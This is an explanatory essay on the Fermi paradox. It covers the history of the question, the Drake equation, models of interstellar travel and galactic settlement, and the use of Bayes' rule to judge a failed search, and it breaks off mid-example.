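# The Fermi paradox: are extraterrestrial civilisations absent, or present and hidden?

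## Fermi's question and the answers it allows

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between the reasons to expect many technological civilisations in our Galaxy and the lack of any sign of them, such as a signal, a structure or a visitor. A technological civilisation here means any group of beings or machines that could cross space, or whose technology we could detect across space. The Galaxy holds about 100 billion stars and is roughly ten billion years old. The Sun and its planets formed only 4.5 billion years ago, so civilisations on older planets could have had a head start of billions of years. By most estimates, a spacefaring civilisation could spread across the Galaxy in far less time than that.

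Two of the many proposed explanations get most of the attention. The first is absence, meaning that no other technological civilisation exists in the Galaxy, or that they are so rare that none has come here. The second is concealed presence, meaning that others, or their machines, are in or near the Solar System and deliberately stay hidden. The best-known version of concealed presence is the zoo hypothesis, in which they leave Earth alone as a sort of nature reserve. Several other answers lie between these two, and they differ on whether anyone has ever visited Earth.

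### The lunch at Los Alamos

The name goes back to a lunch in the summer of 1950 at Los Alamos, the American weapons laboratory in New Mexico. The physicist Enrico Fermi was visiting and ate with three colleagues, Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York. Fermi died four years later and seems to have published nothing on the subject, so the record consists of what the other three remembered. *Where Is Everybody?* (Jones, 1985) contains their letters, written more than thirty years after the lunch.

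On the walk to lunch, the men had talked about flying saucers and a *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men stole the city's dustbins. Fermi called this a reasonable theory, since it explained both the saucers and the missing bins. The talk had moved on by the time they sat down, and then Fermi suddenly asked, where is everybody? They all laughed and understood that he meant extraterrestrials. The letters differ on his exact words and on how many people were at the table.

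Only York remembered much of what followed. In his account, Fermi estimated the chances of Earth-like planets, of life on them, of something like humans, and of technology that lasts. He concluded that we "ought to have been visited long ago and many times over". To explain why we had not been, he suggested that interstellar flight might be impossible or never worth the effort, or that civilisations might not last long enough to try it. York warned Jones that he was much hazier about these last remarks and that Jones should probably discount them.

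Robert Gray argued in *The Fermi Paradox is Neither Fermi's Nor a Paradox* (2015) that Fermi doubted the feasibility of interstellar travel but never doubted that extraterrestrial civilisations exist. He traced the phrase "Fermi's paradox" to a 1977 paper by David Stephenson, 27 years after the lunch. Gray credited the argument itself to the astrophysicist Michael Hart, who published it in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth* (1975), and to Frank Tipler, who extended it in 1980 to self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on. The attribution mattered to Gray in practice because he thought Fermi's prestige kept lending weight to an objection that had already been used against the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI). In 1981 Senator William Proxmire cited Tipler when he cut off the following year's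 money for NASA's SETI programme.

Gray's claim about the phrase is well supported, and he is right that no witness heard Fermi deny that others exist. His account of what Fermi did think is weaker, because it rests mainly on the remarks that York said to discount, and Gray quotes them without York's warning. He also leaves out the sentence just before them, in which Fermi reckons that visitors should have come many times over. Expecting many visits and finding no record of any is already most of the paradox. Ćirković (2016), in *Fermi's Paradox Is a Daunting Problem*, replied to Gray that the historical record is ambiguous and that the name does not matter anyway. Astronomers still use the term "planetary nebulae", though these have nothing to do with planets. Ćirković treats missing visitors as a special case of what the writer and physicist David Brin called the Great Silence, the lack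 of any detectable trace of others, near or far.

### What others added

The argument predates Fermi. In Bernard de Fontenelle's *Conversations on the Plurality of Worlds*, a French bestseller of 1686, a marchioness objects that if the Moon had inhabitants, they would have come to us by now. Fontenelle answers that they may need more time, since Europeans took nearly six thousand years to reach America. Prantzos (2013) retells the exchange in *A joint analysis of the Drake equation and the Fermi paradox* and points out that it was inconclusive because nobody had grounds to think the Moon's inhabitants were any older than us, and we had not visited them either. The modern argument depends on other civilisations having had a head start on ours.

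Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, the Russian pioneer of spaceflight theory, was certain that other worlds were inhabited, so he had to explain their silence. Tsiolkovsky (1933), in *Planets are inhabited by living creatures*, considers two objections, that such beings would have visited us and that they would have shown us some sign of themselves. He replies that it is too early for a visit and that our instruments are too weak to detect the signs. In *The Cosmic Philosophy* (1935), he adds that advanced worlds normally wipe out the imperfect life they find and replace it with their own, but spare a few planets, including Earth, in the hope that these will produce something better if left to develop alone. Finney, Lytkin and Finney (2000), in *Tsiolkovsky and extraterrestrial intelligence*, therefore credit him with both Fermi's question and the kind of answer that the astronomer John Ball named the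 zoo hypothesis in 1973. The 1935 essay was not published until 1981, so it probably did not influence the Western debate of the 1970s.

Hart gave that debate its sharpest form. He started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. He thought his colleagues had ignored this fact because it was not a measurement. If there were other civilisations in the Galaxy, he argued, they would eventually have achieved space travel and settled it, as humans have settled the Earth. He concluded that "they are not here; therefore they do not exist".

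Hart admitted that this was too quick, because something else might explain Fact A. He sorted the rival explanations into four classes and rejected each:

- Physical explanations, on which travel between the stars is too hard. Hart calculated that a fusion-powered ship could reach a tenth of the speed of light with a tolerable load of fuel, and he saw no other fatal obstacle.
- Sociological explanations, on which others could come but choose not to, or destroy themselves first. He put the zoo hypothesis here.
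- Temporal explanations, on which nobody has had time to arrive. Hart thought two million years ample for crossing the Galaxy, about one part in 5,000 of its age. The first travellers would have had to set out, by coincidence, within that last sliver of time before our own space age.
- Explanations on which they have come, though we do not observe them here at present. If they came recently, Hart asked why nobody came earlier. If they came 50 million years ago, he asked why nobody since has come and stayed.

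His reply to the sociological explanations recurs throughout the later literature. If the inhabitants of a planet of the star Vega cared only for spiritual contemplation, that might explain why they stayed at home in 600,000 BC. But cultures change, so the explanation must also hold in 599,000 BC and every millennium after that, and it does not account for the inhabitants of Sirius and Altair at all. This is the universality objection, that an explanation by behaviour must hold for every civilisation at every time. In an earlier review, *Fermi's Paradox*, Ćirković (2009) similarly points out that silencing every civilisation by nuclear war would take a separate war for each. Other things being equal, he prefers explanations in which a single cause silences many civilisations, such as a burst of gamma rays that sterilises a large part of the Galaxy.

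David Viewing published a similar argument in the same year as Hart but drew a different conclusion. The planetary scientist Ian Crawford believes that Viewing was the first to state the paradox outright. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (a technosignature is any observable trace of technology), Crawford (2026) quotes him: all our logic assures us "that they must be there. And yet we do not see them." Viewing saw two possible explanations: intelligent life may be much rarer than people think, or Earth may lie in a region that somebody deliberately keeps in its natural state. Because he claimed only that we do not see extraterrestrials, and not that they are absent from here, as Hart did, Viewing wanted people to keep looking for probes as well as signals. Hart thought an extensive radio search was probably a waste of money.

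### How many now, and how many ever

Neither Hart nor Viewing needed an exact number of civilisations, but the argument does depend on there being, or having been, a good many. The usual tool for thinking about that number is the Drake equation, which the astronomer Frank Drake proposed in 1961:

*N* = *R* × *f*ₚ × *n*ₑ × *f*ₗ × *f*ᵢ × *f*ₜ × *L*

*N* is the number of detectable civilisations in the Galaxy at one time. The seven factors are:

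- *R*, the number of stars that form in the Galaxy each year
- *f*ₚ, the fraction of stars with planets
- *n*ₑ, the average number of habitable planets around each such star
- *f*ₗ, the fraction of habitable planets on which life appears
- *f*ᵢ, the fraction of those on which intelligence appears
- *f*ₜ, the fraction of those on which technology appears
- *L*, the average number of years for which a civilisation remains detectable

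Prantzos simplifies the Drake equation by combining its first six factors into a production rate, *P*, the number of new civilisations per year. If the Galaxy is in a steady state, as many civilisations disappear each year as arise. The number that disappear each year is *N* divided by *L*, so *N* = *P* × *L*. The same formula gives the number of radioactive atoms in a sample that is replenished at a constant rate.

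In an optimistic example, Crawford sets each of the first six factors to one, so that one new civilisation arises every year, and assumes that each civilisation lasts 1,000 years. About 1,000 would then exist now, or one for every hundred million stars. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away (a light-year is the distance light travels in a year), and our searches could easily have missed it. Neighbouring civilisations could hardly hold a conversation either, because an exchange of signals would take longer than either of them lasts.

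But one new civilisation a year for ten billion years makes about ten billion civilisations, or one for every ten stars in the Galaxy. Only one in ten million of them still exists. The total does not depend on the lifetime *L*. Whether civilisations last a century or a million years, the number that have ever existed is the production rate times the age of the Galaxy.

For radio searches the relevant figure is the 1,000, because a signal has to be passing Earth while we listen. For visits it is closer to the ten billion, because a visitor could have come at any point in the Solar System's 4.5 billion years. In Crawford's example, some 4.5 billion civilisations arose in that time. If one in a million of them had sent a single probe here, 4,500 probes would have arrived. The senders could have died out before their probes reached us. A probe moving at a tenth of the speed of light takes 30,000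 years to cover 3,000 light-years, thirty times as long as the civilisations in the example last, and an object left on an airless moon might survive far longer than that.

The example is generous, as Crawford says. Prantzos puts the production of habitable planets at no more than about one every ten years, which would cut the total to a billion even if every such planet produced a civilisation. Nobody knows what fraction do. Published estimates of *N* run from two million to fewer than a hundred, and Prantzos regards guessing the factors as rather meaningless. These doubts do not remove the gap between the number of civilisations alive now and the number that have ever existed. If civilisations arise only once in a thousand years and last a thousand years each, there will be about one in the Galaxy at any time, but ten million will have come and gone. With Prantzos's supply of planets, the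 total falls to about one only if the combined chance of life, intelligence and technology on a habitable planet is around one in a billion. That may well be the true figure, but it is a much stronger claim than that few civilisations are alive today.

### The argument, premise by premise

With the possible visitors spread over the whole history of the Galaxy, the paradox comes down to six statements that cannot all be true:

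1. Other technological civilisations have arisen in the Galaxy.
2. Some of them could travel between the stars or send machines.
3. There has been enough time for them to reach the Solar System.
4. If some had the means and the time, at least one would have come.
5. If anyone had come, we would know.
6. We know of no one who has come.

The first four premises imply that someone came. With the fifth, they imply that we should know about it, which contradicts the sixth. So at least one premise is false, and each proposed solution to the paradox is a choice of which to reject. Hart rejects premise 1. The explanations he calls physical would make premise 2 false, the temporal ones premise 3, and most of the sociological ones premise 4. (Self-destruction belongs with premise 2 if it happens before anyone learns to travel.) Anyone who thinks that visitors came and left no obvious trace, or that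 they are here and hidden, rejects premise 5. People who take UFO reports as sightings of alien craft reject premise 6.

Prantzos has a shorter list of premises: we are not alone, we are typical, interstellar travel is not too difficult and some civilisations have undertaken it, and settling the Galaxy is fairly quick. From these he deduces that "they should be here". He notes that believers in extraterrestrial intelligence usually give up easy travel or quick settlement, while their opponents keep both and give up the idea that we are typical. His list, like most statements of the paradox, has no premise about whether we would notice visitors. Once that premise is made explicit, the possible answers fall into five groups.

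| Answer | Premise it contradicts | What it implies about visits to Earth |
|---|---|---|
| No one else exists | 1 (others arose) | No visit has ever happened |
| Others exist but never came | 2, 3 or 4 (means, time or will) | No visit so far, though one may still happen |
| Someone came and left | 5 (we would know) | At least one visit, perhaps long before humans; traces may survive |
| Someone is here unnoticed | 5 (we would know) | A visit is going on now, most likely by a machine; a thorough search should find it |
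| Someone is here and hiding | 5 (we would know) | A visit is going on now; even a thorough search may fail |

The zoo hypothesis does not fit neatly into one row. Hart counted it among the reasons for not coming to Earth. Other civilisations could have agreed to stay out of the Solar System and to hide their distant activities from us. The zoo hypothesis would then be true even if none of them had ever visited Earth.

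### "Not here" and "not found"

Premises 5 and 6 together take the place of Hart's Fact A, which is that no beings from space are on Earth now. The observation is only that we have not found any. Inferring Fact A from it requires premise 5, that we would know if they were here. Hart never argues for this premise, and he calls Fact A "clearly empirical". He correctly notes that the suggestion that extraterrestrials are on Earth now, which he calls the UFO hypothesis, denies Fact A rather than explaining it. He then declines to give his reasons for rejecting the hypothesis, on the ground that very few astronomers believe it.

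Robert Freitas, an early advocate of searching the Solar System for alien artefacts, made this gap his main complaint. In *There Is No Fermi Paradox*, Freitas (1985) wrote the argument as a chain of conditional statements and objected to the last step, which requires extraterrestrials to be absent, because nobody has established whether they are. Even Ćirković, who takes the paradox very seriously, wavers on this point. In his 2009 review, he says that the Solar System is obviously not colonised, but a few lines later he calls the absence of visitors from it "still an act of faith", given how much space it contains. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) use clearer terms in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, where they call the apparent lifelessness of the universe the "Fermi observation" and keep it separate from any inference from it.

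How much this weakens Hart's argument depends on the kind of visitor. We could hardly fail to notice a civilisation that had settled the Earth. Crawford adds that if anyone had ever taken over the planet for their own purposes, our evolutionary history would not have remained intact and we would not be here. Premise 5 is therefore about as safe as a premise of this kind can be when applied to settlers. It is much less safe for a dead probe among the asteroids, and it may be false for a visitor who takes trouble to stay hidden.

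Hart could fairly reply that he meant only settlers. His definition of Fact A allows, in a parenthesis, that visitors may have come in the past, so long as none of them stayed. Fact A is very well supported on this narrow reading, but premise 4 must then claim that somebody would have come to Earth *and settled it*. The narrow reading is compatible with a civilisation that explores by probe and never settles anywhere. The wider reading, that there are no alien artefacts anywhere in the Solar System, would rule out such a civilisation, but nobody has searched well enough to assert it.

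### "The zoo hypothesis or nothing"

Half a century after Viewing, Crawford and Schulze-Makuch (2024) formally reached the same pair of resolutions. In *Is the apparent absence of extraterrestrial technological civilizations down to the zoo...*, they review the attempts to solve the paradox and find that only two survive: either technological civilisations are extremely rare or absent in the Galaxy, or they exist and are deliberately hiding from us. They do not much like the second, the zoo hypothesis. They keep it because they judge the other explanations that allow for a crowded Galaxy to be even worse, according to *Can the 'Zoo Hypothesis' Be Saved?* (2024), an account of the paper on the interstellar exploration website Centauri Dreams.

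This argument works by elimination, so it is only as strong as the case against the answers it rules out. Much of that case is the universality objection, which depends heavily on how many civilisations there have been. Suppose each civilisation independently has a one in a thousand chance of ever settling the Galaxy. If there have been ten civilisations, the chance that none has settled it is 99 per cent. If there have been 10,000, the chance is about one in 20,000, and if there have been ten billion, it is effectively zero. Prantzos reaches a similar view with a rougher argument. He allows explanations based on behaviour when there are few civilisations but distrusts them when there are more than about a hundred, a threshold he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

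So the "nothing" in the slogan also includes a Galaxy with a handful of civilisations that never came here, each for its own reasons. Someone who believes in that Galaxy agrees with Crawford and Schulze-Makuch, even though the belief falls under "others exist but never came" in the table above, rather than "no one else exists".

Two kinds of answer might not fit the choice between absent and hidden civilisations. One is a common cause that stops every civilisation, however many there are. If interstellar travel is physically impossible, the calculation that treats civilisations' chances as independent does not apply, and the Galaxy may be full of civilisations that neither hide nor visit. The other is a visit that nobody tried to conceal. A probe that came and went, or that lies unrecognised on some small body, requires no agreement among civilisations and no effort to deceive us. It leaves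 unexplained why its senders, and everyone else with the means, have not settled the Earth in billions of years. Hart's objection applies again here, since a reason that holds for 90 per cent of civilisations is not enough. But that objection concerns the absence of settlers and gives no reason to doubt that a probe is there. Crawford himself wants a systematic search of the Solar System for artefacts, because he thinks nothing else can limit the possibility that someone has passed this way.

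## Could anyone have reached us by now?

Three of the six premises concern travel. Other civilisations must have had the means to travel between stars and enough time to reach the Solar System, and at least one of them must have made the trip. Hart defended the first two premises with a short calculation. Later authors have mostly kept his method but changed his assumptions to include slower ships, machines instead of crews, colonies that die out and stars that move.

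### Hart's ship and frontier

Sirius, one of the nearest stars, is 88 years away at a tenth of the speed of light. Hart thought that travellers might sleep through such a trip, or live for thousands of years anyway, or simply have children on the way. That left the fuel. At a tenth of light speed, a ship of mass *M* has a kinetic energy of about 0.005 *Mc*², where *c* is the speed of light. Fusing a mass *F* of hydrogen into helium releases about 0.007 *Fc*². Hart assumed that only a third of this would end up as motion of the ship:

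0.005 *Mc*² = ⅓ × 0.007 *Fc*², so *F* ≈ 2.14 *M*

Ship and fuel together then weigh 3.14 times as much as the ship alone. But the ship also has to stop, so it must carry its braking fuel up to full speed, which multiplies the starting mass by 3.14 again, to about 9.9 times that of the ship. Travelling slightly slower, at 0.09*c*, cuts the ratio of fuel to ship from about 9:1 to 6.5:1.

Suppose a civilisation sends ships to the hundred nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and each colony later does the same. If the colonies don't pause between voyages, the frontier advances at a tenth of light speed and crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If they wait about as long between voyages as a voyage takes, the time doubles. Hart saw no real chance that such settlers would miss the Sun. Even if one neighbouring colony ignored it, he argued, settlers from another would visit within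 a few thousand years. Later critics have challenged this assumption more successfully than his assumptions about the ship.

In arguing against latecomers, Hart compared two million years of travel with the whole age of the Galaxy, but civilisations cannot have been possible for all of that time. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, works from Kepler-444, a star about 11 billion years old with five planets smaller than Earth. If life there took 4.5 billion years to develop technology, as it did here, technology could have appeared about 6.5 billion years ago. Two million years is about 1/3,000 of that time, compared with 1/5,000 of the Galaxy's age, so it is only slightly more likely that other civilisations arose too recently to have reached us.

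### Machines instead of settlers

Hart's ship still has to keep people alive for decades or centuries. Frank Tipler replaced them with machines in a 1980 paper, which also appeared in Catalan as *Els essers intel·ligents extraterrestres no existeixen* (Tipler, 1981). He proposed sending a universal constructor, a machine that can build anything, including itself, from raw material and a program. The mathematician John von Neumann had shown that such a machine is possible in theory. The constructor needs no habitable planet, because it mines asteroids and comets, which Tipler expected to find around nearly every star. It copies itself and its rocket, sends the copies to the next stars, explores the system and reports home. If its makers want colonies, it can assemble a fertilised egg cell from stored genetic information, grow it in an artificial womb and have robots raise the child. The biologist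 Ornstein (1982), in *Extraterrestrial intelligence*, noted that Tipler's machines avoid the expense and fragility of Hart's settlers.

Such a machine could travel on slow rockets. Tipler cites Hunter's point that a chemical rocket could swing past Jupiter, fire its engine close to the Sun and leave the Solar System at about 90 kilometres per second, or 0.0003*c*. Tipler calculated that a probe at that speed would take 10,000 to 100,000 years to reach the nearest stars, and that its descendants would explore the whole Galaxy in 300 million years. If probes travelled at 0.05*c* between stars five light-years apart and took a century to build each new generation, each hop would take 200 years and exploring the Galaxy would take four million. Tipler estimated that three slow probes would cost about three billion dollars, which was a tenth of the cost of the Apollo programme and less than the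 cost of running a powerful radio beacon for a few hundred years.

Tipler aimed this comparison at the radio searchers, who expected signals from civilisations at least as advanced as ours. Such civilisations would already have the rockets. They would lack only the computers, as we did, and he thought they would soon have those too. He concluded that any civilisation able to signal us could also have sent a probe.

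Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that self-replicating machines would be too dangerous to build, since they might mutate and consume the Galaxy. Barlow (2012), in *Galactic exploration by directed self-replicating probes*, tries to address this concern with a more controlled design. His probes fly at 0.01*c*, travel up to 100 light-years at a time and spend 1,000 years building a factory at each stop. A 100-light-year trip and the stop that follows take 11,000 years, so the probes would spread across the Galaxy in about ten million years. That requires only about 1,000 generations and some 400 billion factories. Barlow compares this with the 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a human lifetime, but the comparison only partly addresses the concern, because cell divisions sometimes go wrong and cause cancer.

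He also keeps the probes under their senders' control. Every hundred years the first colonies ask home whether to continue, and if they hear nothing for 1,000 years, they shut the project down. This makes the probes safer, but it weakens Tipler's inference from their absence, because exploration ends when the senders die or lose interest. By Barlow's formula, if a new civilisation arises every 10,000 years, each must keep exploring for about a million years before a typical place in the Galaxy is within reach of an active explorer.

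Sagan and Newman also suggested that some civilisations build machines to hunt down others' probes. Kipping rejects this because Duncan Forgan found in a 2019 study that such hunters do not generally reduce the number of probes by much.

### Slow growth and empty pockets

Sagan and Newman countered Hart's argument with a model in which settlement spreads slowly, which Drake (1985) compares to the diffusion of a gas. In the model, only well-populated planets send out ships, and civilisations that intend to last keep their population growth very low. According to *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback, Frank and colleagues, 2019), Sagan and Newman found that filling the Galaxy could take about as long as the Galaxy's age, or longer. They also thought that any urge to colonise would pass. If it lasted less than three million years, we should not expect colonists to have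 reached Earth.

The result depends heavily on the growth rate. In 1978 Eric Jones simulated settlement driven by population growth, and his simulated frontier advanced at 6 per cent of the ships' speed. With ships travelling at Hart's speed, it would still cross the Galaxy in under 20 million years. The assumption that population growth drives settlement is also weak. Jason Wright and colleagues objected in 2014 that emigration to other stars can hardly relieve overcrowding, and that most human migrations probably had other causes. Even a civilisation with a steady population may contain a few people who want to go.

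Landis (1998), in *The Fermi Paradox*, proposed a model in which colonisation leaves gaps in the Galaxy even if not every civilisation is reluctant to expand. He assumed that ships have a maximum range and that each colony, cut off from its founders by the delay in communication, soon develops its own culture. The new culture sends out colonies with probability *P* and never does so with probability 1 − *P*. Mathematicians call this a percolation problem, because the same mathematics describes water seeping through porous rock. The outcome depends on whether *P* is above or below a critical value.

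In a simplified case, a colonising culture can reach five new systems, and each colony has a probability *P* of becoming a colonising culture itself. Each colonising culture then founds 5*P* others on average. If that number is below one, every chain of colonies eventually dies out. If it is well above one, colonies fill nearly everything, leaving only small empty pockets surrounded by cultures that do not colonise further. Near the critical value between these outcomes, there are both settled and empty regions of every size, and Earth might lie in an empty one.

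The walls hold only if the cultures that form them never change their minds and nobody flies past them. Barlow therefore thinks percolation describes probes poorly. His colonies send out many more than five probes each, and they would notice an unexplored region and send more. Centauri Dreams' *New Models of Galactic Expansion* (2012) describes a three-dimensional model, by Hair and Hedman, in which most of the large voids fill in over time. In several runs of 250,000 simulated years, the largest void was about 30 light-years across. Hair and Hedman argue that Earth cannot be in a void that small, because the neighbours would have picked up our broadcasts by now. Even if they had, they would not have had time to reach us. A ship travelling at a tenth of light speed that left a star 15 light-years away when our first broadcasts arrived would still be on its way. Galera, Galanti and Kinouchi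 have since built another percolation model in which large voids survive and settlement is slow, so whether voids last depends a good deal on the model's rules.

### Stars that move

Nearly all of these models treat the stars as fixed. Stars near the Sun drift past one another at about 30 kilometres per second, so a colony with no neighbours in range eventually gets new ones, and a barrier of cultures that don't expand breaks up. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues simulated settlement among moving stars, with ships of limited speed and range and only some systems worth settling. The fastest stars carry their colonies at about 100 kilometres per second, so the frontier crosses the Galaxy in at most about 300 million years, however slow the ships and however scarce the targets. Going from one settled system to 100 billion takes only 36 doublings, and there is also plenty of time for these unless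 opportunities to settle are extremely rare.

| What travels | Speed | Time to cross the Galaxy |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed ships (Hart) | 0.1*c* | 650,000 years, or 1.3 million with pauses |
| Fast probes (Tipler) | 0.05*c* | 4 million years |
| Directed probes (Barlow) | 0.01*c* | 10 million years |
| Probes on chemical rockets (Tipler) | 0.0003*c* | 300 million years |
| Very slow ships among moving stars (Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues) | That of the fastest stars | At most 300 million years |

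These times are all short compared with the age of the Galaxy, but the longest weaken Hart's argument from coincidence. If the crossing takes 300 million years and civilisations have been possible for 6.5 billion, there is about a one in twenty chance that a single rival started too late to be sure of reaching us by now. With two rivals, the chance that both started too late is about one in 500. So "nobody has had time" is a tolerable answer if the Galaxy is nearly empty and the ships are very slow.

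A Galaxy that somebody settled once need not be full today. Suppose that a colony lasts *T*ₛ years on average before it dies or stops launching ships, and that it gets a chance to settle another system every *T*ₗ years. The fraction *X* of suitable systems with a living colony then changes at the rate

d*X*/d*t* = *X*(1 − *X*)/*T*ₗ − *X*/*T*ₛ

The first term represents new settlements, each of which requires a settled system and an empty one. The second represents colonies dying out. The two balance when *X* = 1 − *T*ₗ/*T*ₛ. If colonies last a million years and get a chance to settle another system every 900,000 years, they occupy a tenth of the suitable systems. If they last less than 900,000 years, eventually none remain.

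The probability that a suitable system stays empty for a time *t* is e raised to the power −*Xt*/*T*ₗ. In one case that Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues discuss, colonies last a million years and only 3 per cent of systems are suitable. The percentage is low because of what they call the Aurora effect, after Kim Stanley Robinson's novel about a world that looks habitable but is unsuitable for settlers. In this case, Earth has roughly a 10 per cent chance of having had no settlers in the past million years. In other simulations, groups of neighbouring systems kept resettling one another even where the formula predicted extinction, and large empty regions separated the groups. In one of these simulations, a system had an 89 per cent chance of going a million years without settlers.

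This is enough to refute Hart's inference from "they are not here" to "they do not exist". But a million years is a very short part of the Earth's history. By the same formula, if the Earth has a 10 per cent chance of staying unsettled for one million years, it has a one in ten billion chance of staying unsettled for ten million. In a Galaxy like that, settlers would have come to Earth again and again, and the model explains only why none are here now. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues allow for this, arguing that a settlement that lasted 10,000 years and ended four billion years ago would almost certainly have left no record in the rocks. Their answer is therefore partly that settlers came and left, and it depends on all of them having left life here more or less as it was.

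They also suggest that nobody may ever have settled Earth if it lies in one of the voids between clusters. That is less plausible over the Sun's whole lifetime, because a star drifting at 30 kilometres per second moves 100 light-years in a million years and would pass through many regions. Earth is more likely to have stayed unsettled if the Solar System is one of the unsuitable systems.

None of this rules out machines having reached us. A probe can use an asteroid belt whatever the planets are like, and Kipping expects the Aurora effect to matter much less for machines than for settlers. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) attributes the voids to the limited lifetimes of settlements and concludes that the paradox still applies to self-replicating probes.

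### One launch in a million galaxies

If probes can cross our Galaxy in a small fraction of its age, they can also go on to others. Tipler had suggested as much, but he never worked out the effect of the expansion of the universe, which carries the targets away from the probes. Kipping does so with a deliberately simple model. It has three parameters:

- *λ*, the rate at which launches occur in each galaxy
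- *u*, the speed at which the probes spread
- *s*, the earliest time at which a launch is possible

Each launch starts a sphere of probes that grows for ever and permanently changes every galaxy it reaches. By time *t*, the filled fraction of the universe is

*f* = 1 − exp[ −*λ*(*t* − *s*) − *λn* ∫ (4π/3) *r*³ d*t*′ ]

Here *n* is the number of galaxies per unit volume, and *r* is the distance that probes launched at time *t*′ have covered by time *t*, allowing for the expansion of space. The integral runs over all launch times from *s* to *t*. The first term in the brackets gives the expected number of launches inside a given galaxy, and the second gives the expected number of spheres that have reached it from elsewhere. If launches happen at random, the probability that neither has happened to a galaxy is e raised to minus the total. The filled fraction is 1 minus this probability.

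Kipping assumes that the earliest launch came 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and that probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light. Half the universe is then full today if only one galaxy in a million has ever produced a launch. With a more cautious starting date of 7.3 billion years, it takes one galaxy in 240,000. The volume each launch fills grows with the cube of the speed, so for probes travelling at nearly the speed of light, one galaxy in a billion is enough with the earlier date. The filled fraction also rises quickly with the number of launches, and ten times as many as it takes to fill half the universe would fill 99.9 per cent of it.

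The model leaves out all the factors that make the results of Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues so different. Its probes never fail, stop or run into one another, and they need no suitable worlds. Kipping acknowledges this and defends the model as a baseline that others can complicate later. He also sets a high bar for a "filled" galaxy, which must no longer produce observers like us. The result therefore applies to expansion that never stops and transforms whatever it reaches, and it puts no limit on civilisations that send a quiet probe to every star and leave the planets alone. What our own existence adds to the result is a separate question.

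### They exist but do not travel

Many people who expect the Galaxy to be inhabited think that other civilisations stay at home. The universality objection is that every one of them would have to. If *n* civilisations each have an independent chance *p* of ever starting to spread, the chance that none does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is close to one only when *p* is much smaller than 1/*n*. Wright and colleagues (2014) coined the term "monocultural fallacy" for explanations that ignore this and treat all extraterrestrials as if they shared one culture. Since each colony can decide for itself, there are more independent decisions than civilisations. Hart also complained that nobody had proposed a way to test explanations of this kind.

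On Kipping's figures, the objection applies far beyond the Galaxy. If each galaxy has produced 100,000 civilisations, a million galaxies have produced 100 billion. If more than about one of those had ever launched probes that kept spreading at a tenth of light speed, most of the universe would be full by now. Contentment or caution could explain why it is not full only if it had restrained virtually all of them.

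A limit on technology set by physics looks more promising because, as Corbet (2025) points out in *A Less Terrifying Universe*, it would apply to every civilisation regardless of its biology or society. He assumes that technology levels off somewhat above our own and that the Galaxy holds a modest number of civilisations at that level. He picks 100,000, roughly the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between a single civilisation and ten billion. As signs that progress may already be slowing, he cites less disruptive papers and patents, slower gains in computer chips and a fall in American energy use per person since 1979. But we cannot tell from a few decades of one civilisation's history where the limit is, if physics imposes one at all.

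Corbet accepts that even with his ceiling on technology, civilisations could reach the nearest stars. His explorers stop because of boredom and fear. Once they have met about 100 civilisations much like their own, they no longer think meeting another is worth the risk of their probes turning dangerous. In his toy model, probes that spread at 0.001*c* meet 100 civilisations in about 1.85 million years, within some 1,800 light-years of home. Each explorer covers about 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy.

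These numbers do not explain an absence of probes here. If 100,000 civilisations each explore 0.1 per cent of the Galaxy, an average star lies inside the territory of 100 of them. Even if every explorer satisfies the curiosity of the 100 civilisations it meets, it takes 1,000 explorers to satisfy all 100,000, and the explorers' combined territories are as large as the Galaxy. Corbet's better argument is that civilisations may detect each other's stray radio signals first and never send probes. But this is also a claim about what every civilisation decides, and he concedes that it may be the weakest part of his case.

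A physical limit avoids the universality objection only if it is severe enough to prevent travel. A low top speed is not enough, since ships moving at 30 kilometres per second, a speed we can already reach, would still fill the Galaxy. Some people have suggested unknown hazards, such as centimetre-sized grains between the stars that would destroy a fast ship. Drake replies that studies of meteors don't support this, and the grains would be less dangerous to a slower ship.

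A limit on range would hinder settlement more. With the speeds and spacing of stars near the Sun, another star comes within one light-year of a given star about once every 1.4 million years. If no ship could survive a trip longer than one light-year, a colony that lasted less than 1.4 million years would usually die before it could found another, and settlement would eventually stop. This explanation assumes both that ships have a short range and that colonies are short-lived. Physics would limit the range for every civilisation, but the lifetime of colonies could differ from one civilisation to the next, so the universality objection applies in full to the second assumption.

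The energy needed for interstellar travel might keep settlers at home. Hart's fuel ratio makes that energy look small because it leaves out the size of the ship. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues cite a 2012 estimate by Ashworth that a ship carrying 10,000 people at 0.05*c* would need 6,900 zettajoules, more than 10,000 times what humanity now uses in a year. A civilisation of 900 billion people spread across its own solar system would have to devote its entire energy output to a single ship for six years. Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues think it possible that the energy required is prohibitive for every civilisation.

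Tipler's probes avoid that expense, so his argument depends mainly on whether it is possible to build a machine that can travel for thousands of years and then make a working copy of itself out of an asteroid. No known physical law forbids this, though nobody has yet built a universal constructor that works in space. Tipler pointed out that a human being is already a universal constructor, but one adapted to the surface of the Earth.

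## How much a failed search proves

If civilisations can cross the Galaxy in a small fraction of its age, the case that none exists depends on what we can infer from not having found any. The saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is true only if we had no chance of finding the evidence. When a search would probably have found something, its failure is a reason to think nothing is there. The strength of that reason depends on the detection probability, which is the chance that the search would have succeeded if there had been something to find.

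### Bayes' rule for a failed search

Let *p* be the prior, the probability we give to somebody being in a certain place before we look. We then search with detection probability *d* and find nothing. This can happen in two ways. Either somebody is there and we missed them, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or nobody is there, which has probability 1 − *p*. Bayes' rule gives the new probability of presence as the first of these divided by the sum of both:

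P(present, given that we found nothing) = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)]

Starting from a prior of 50 per cent:

- A search with a 90 per cent detection probability leaves 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.5), or 9 per cent.
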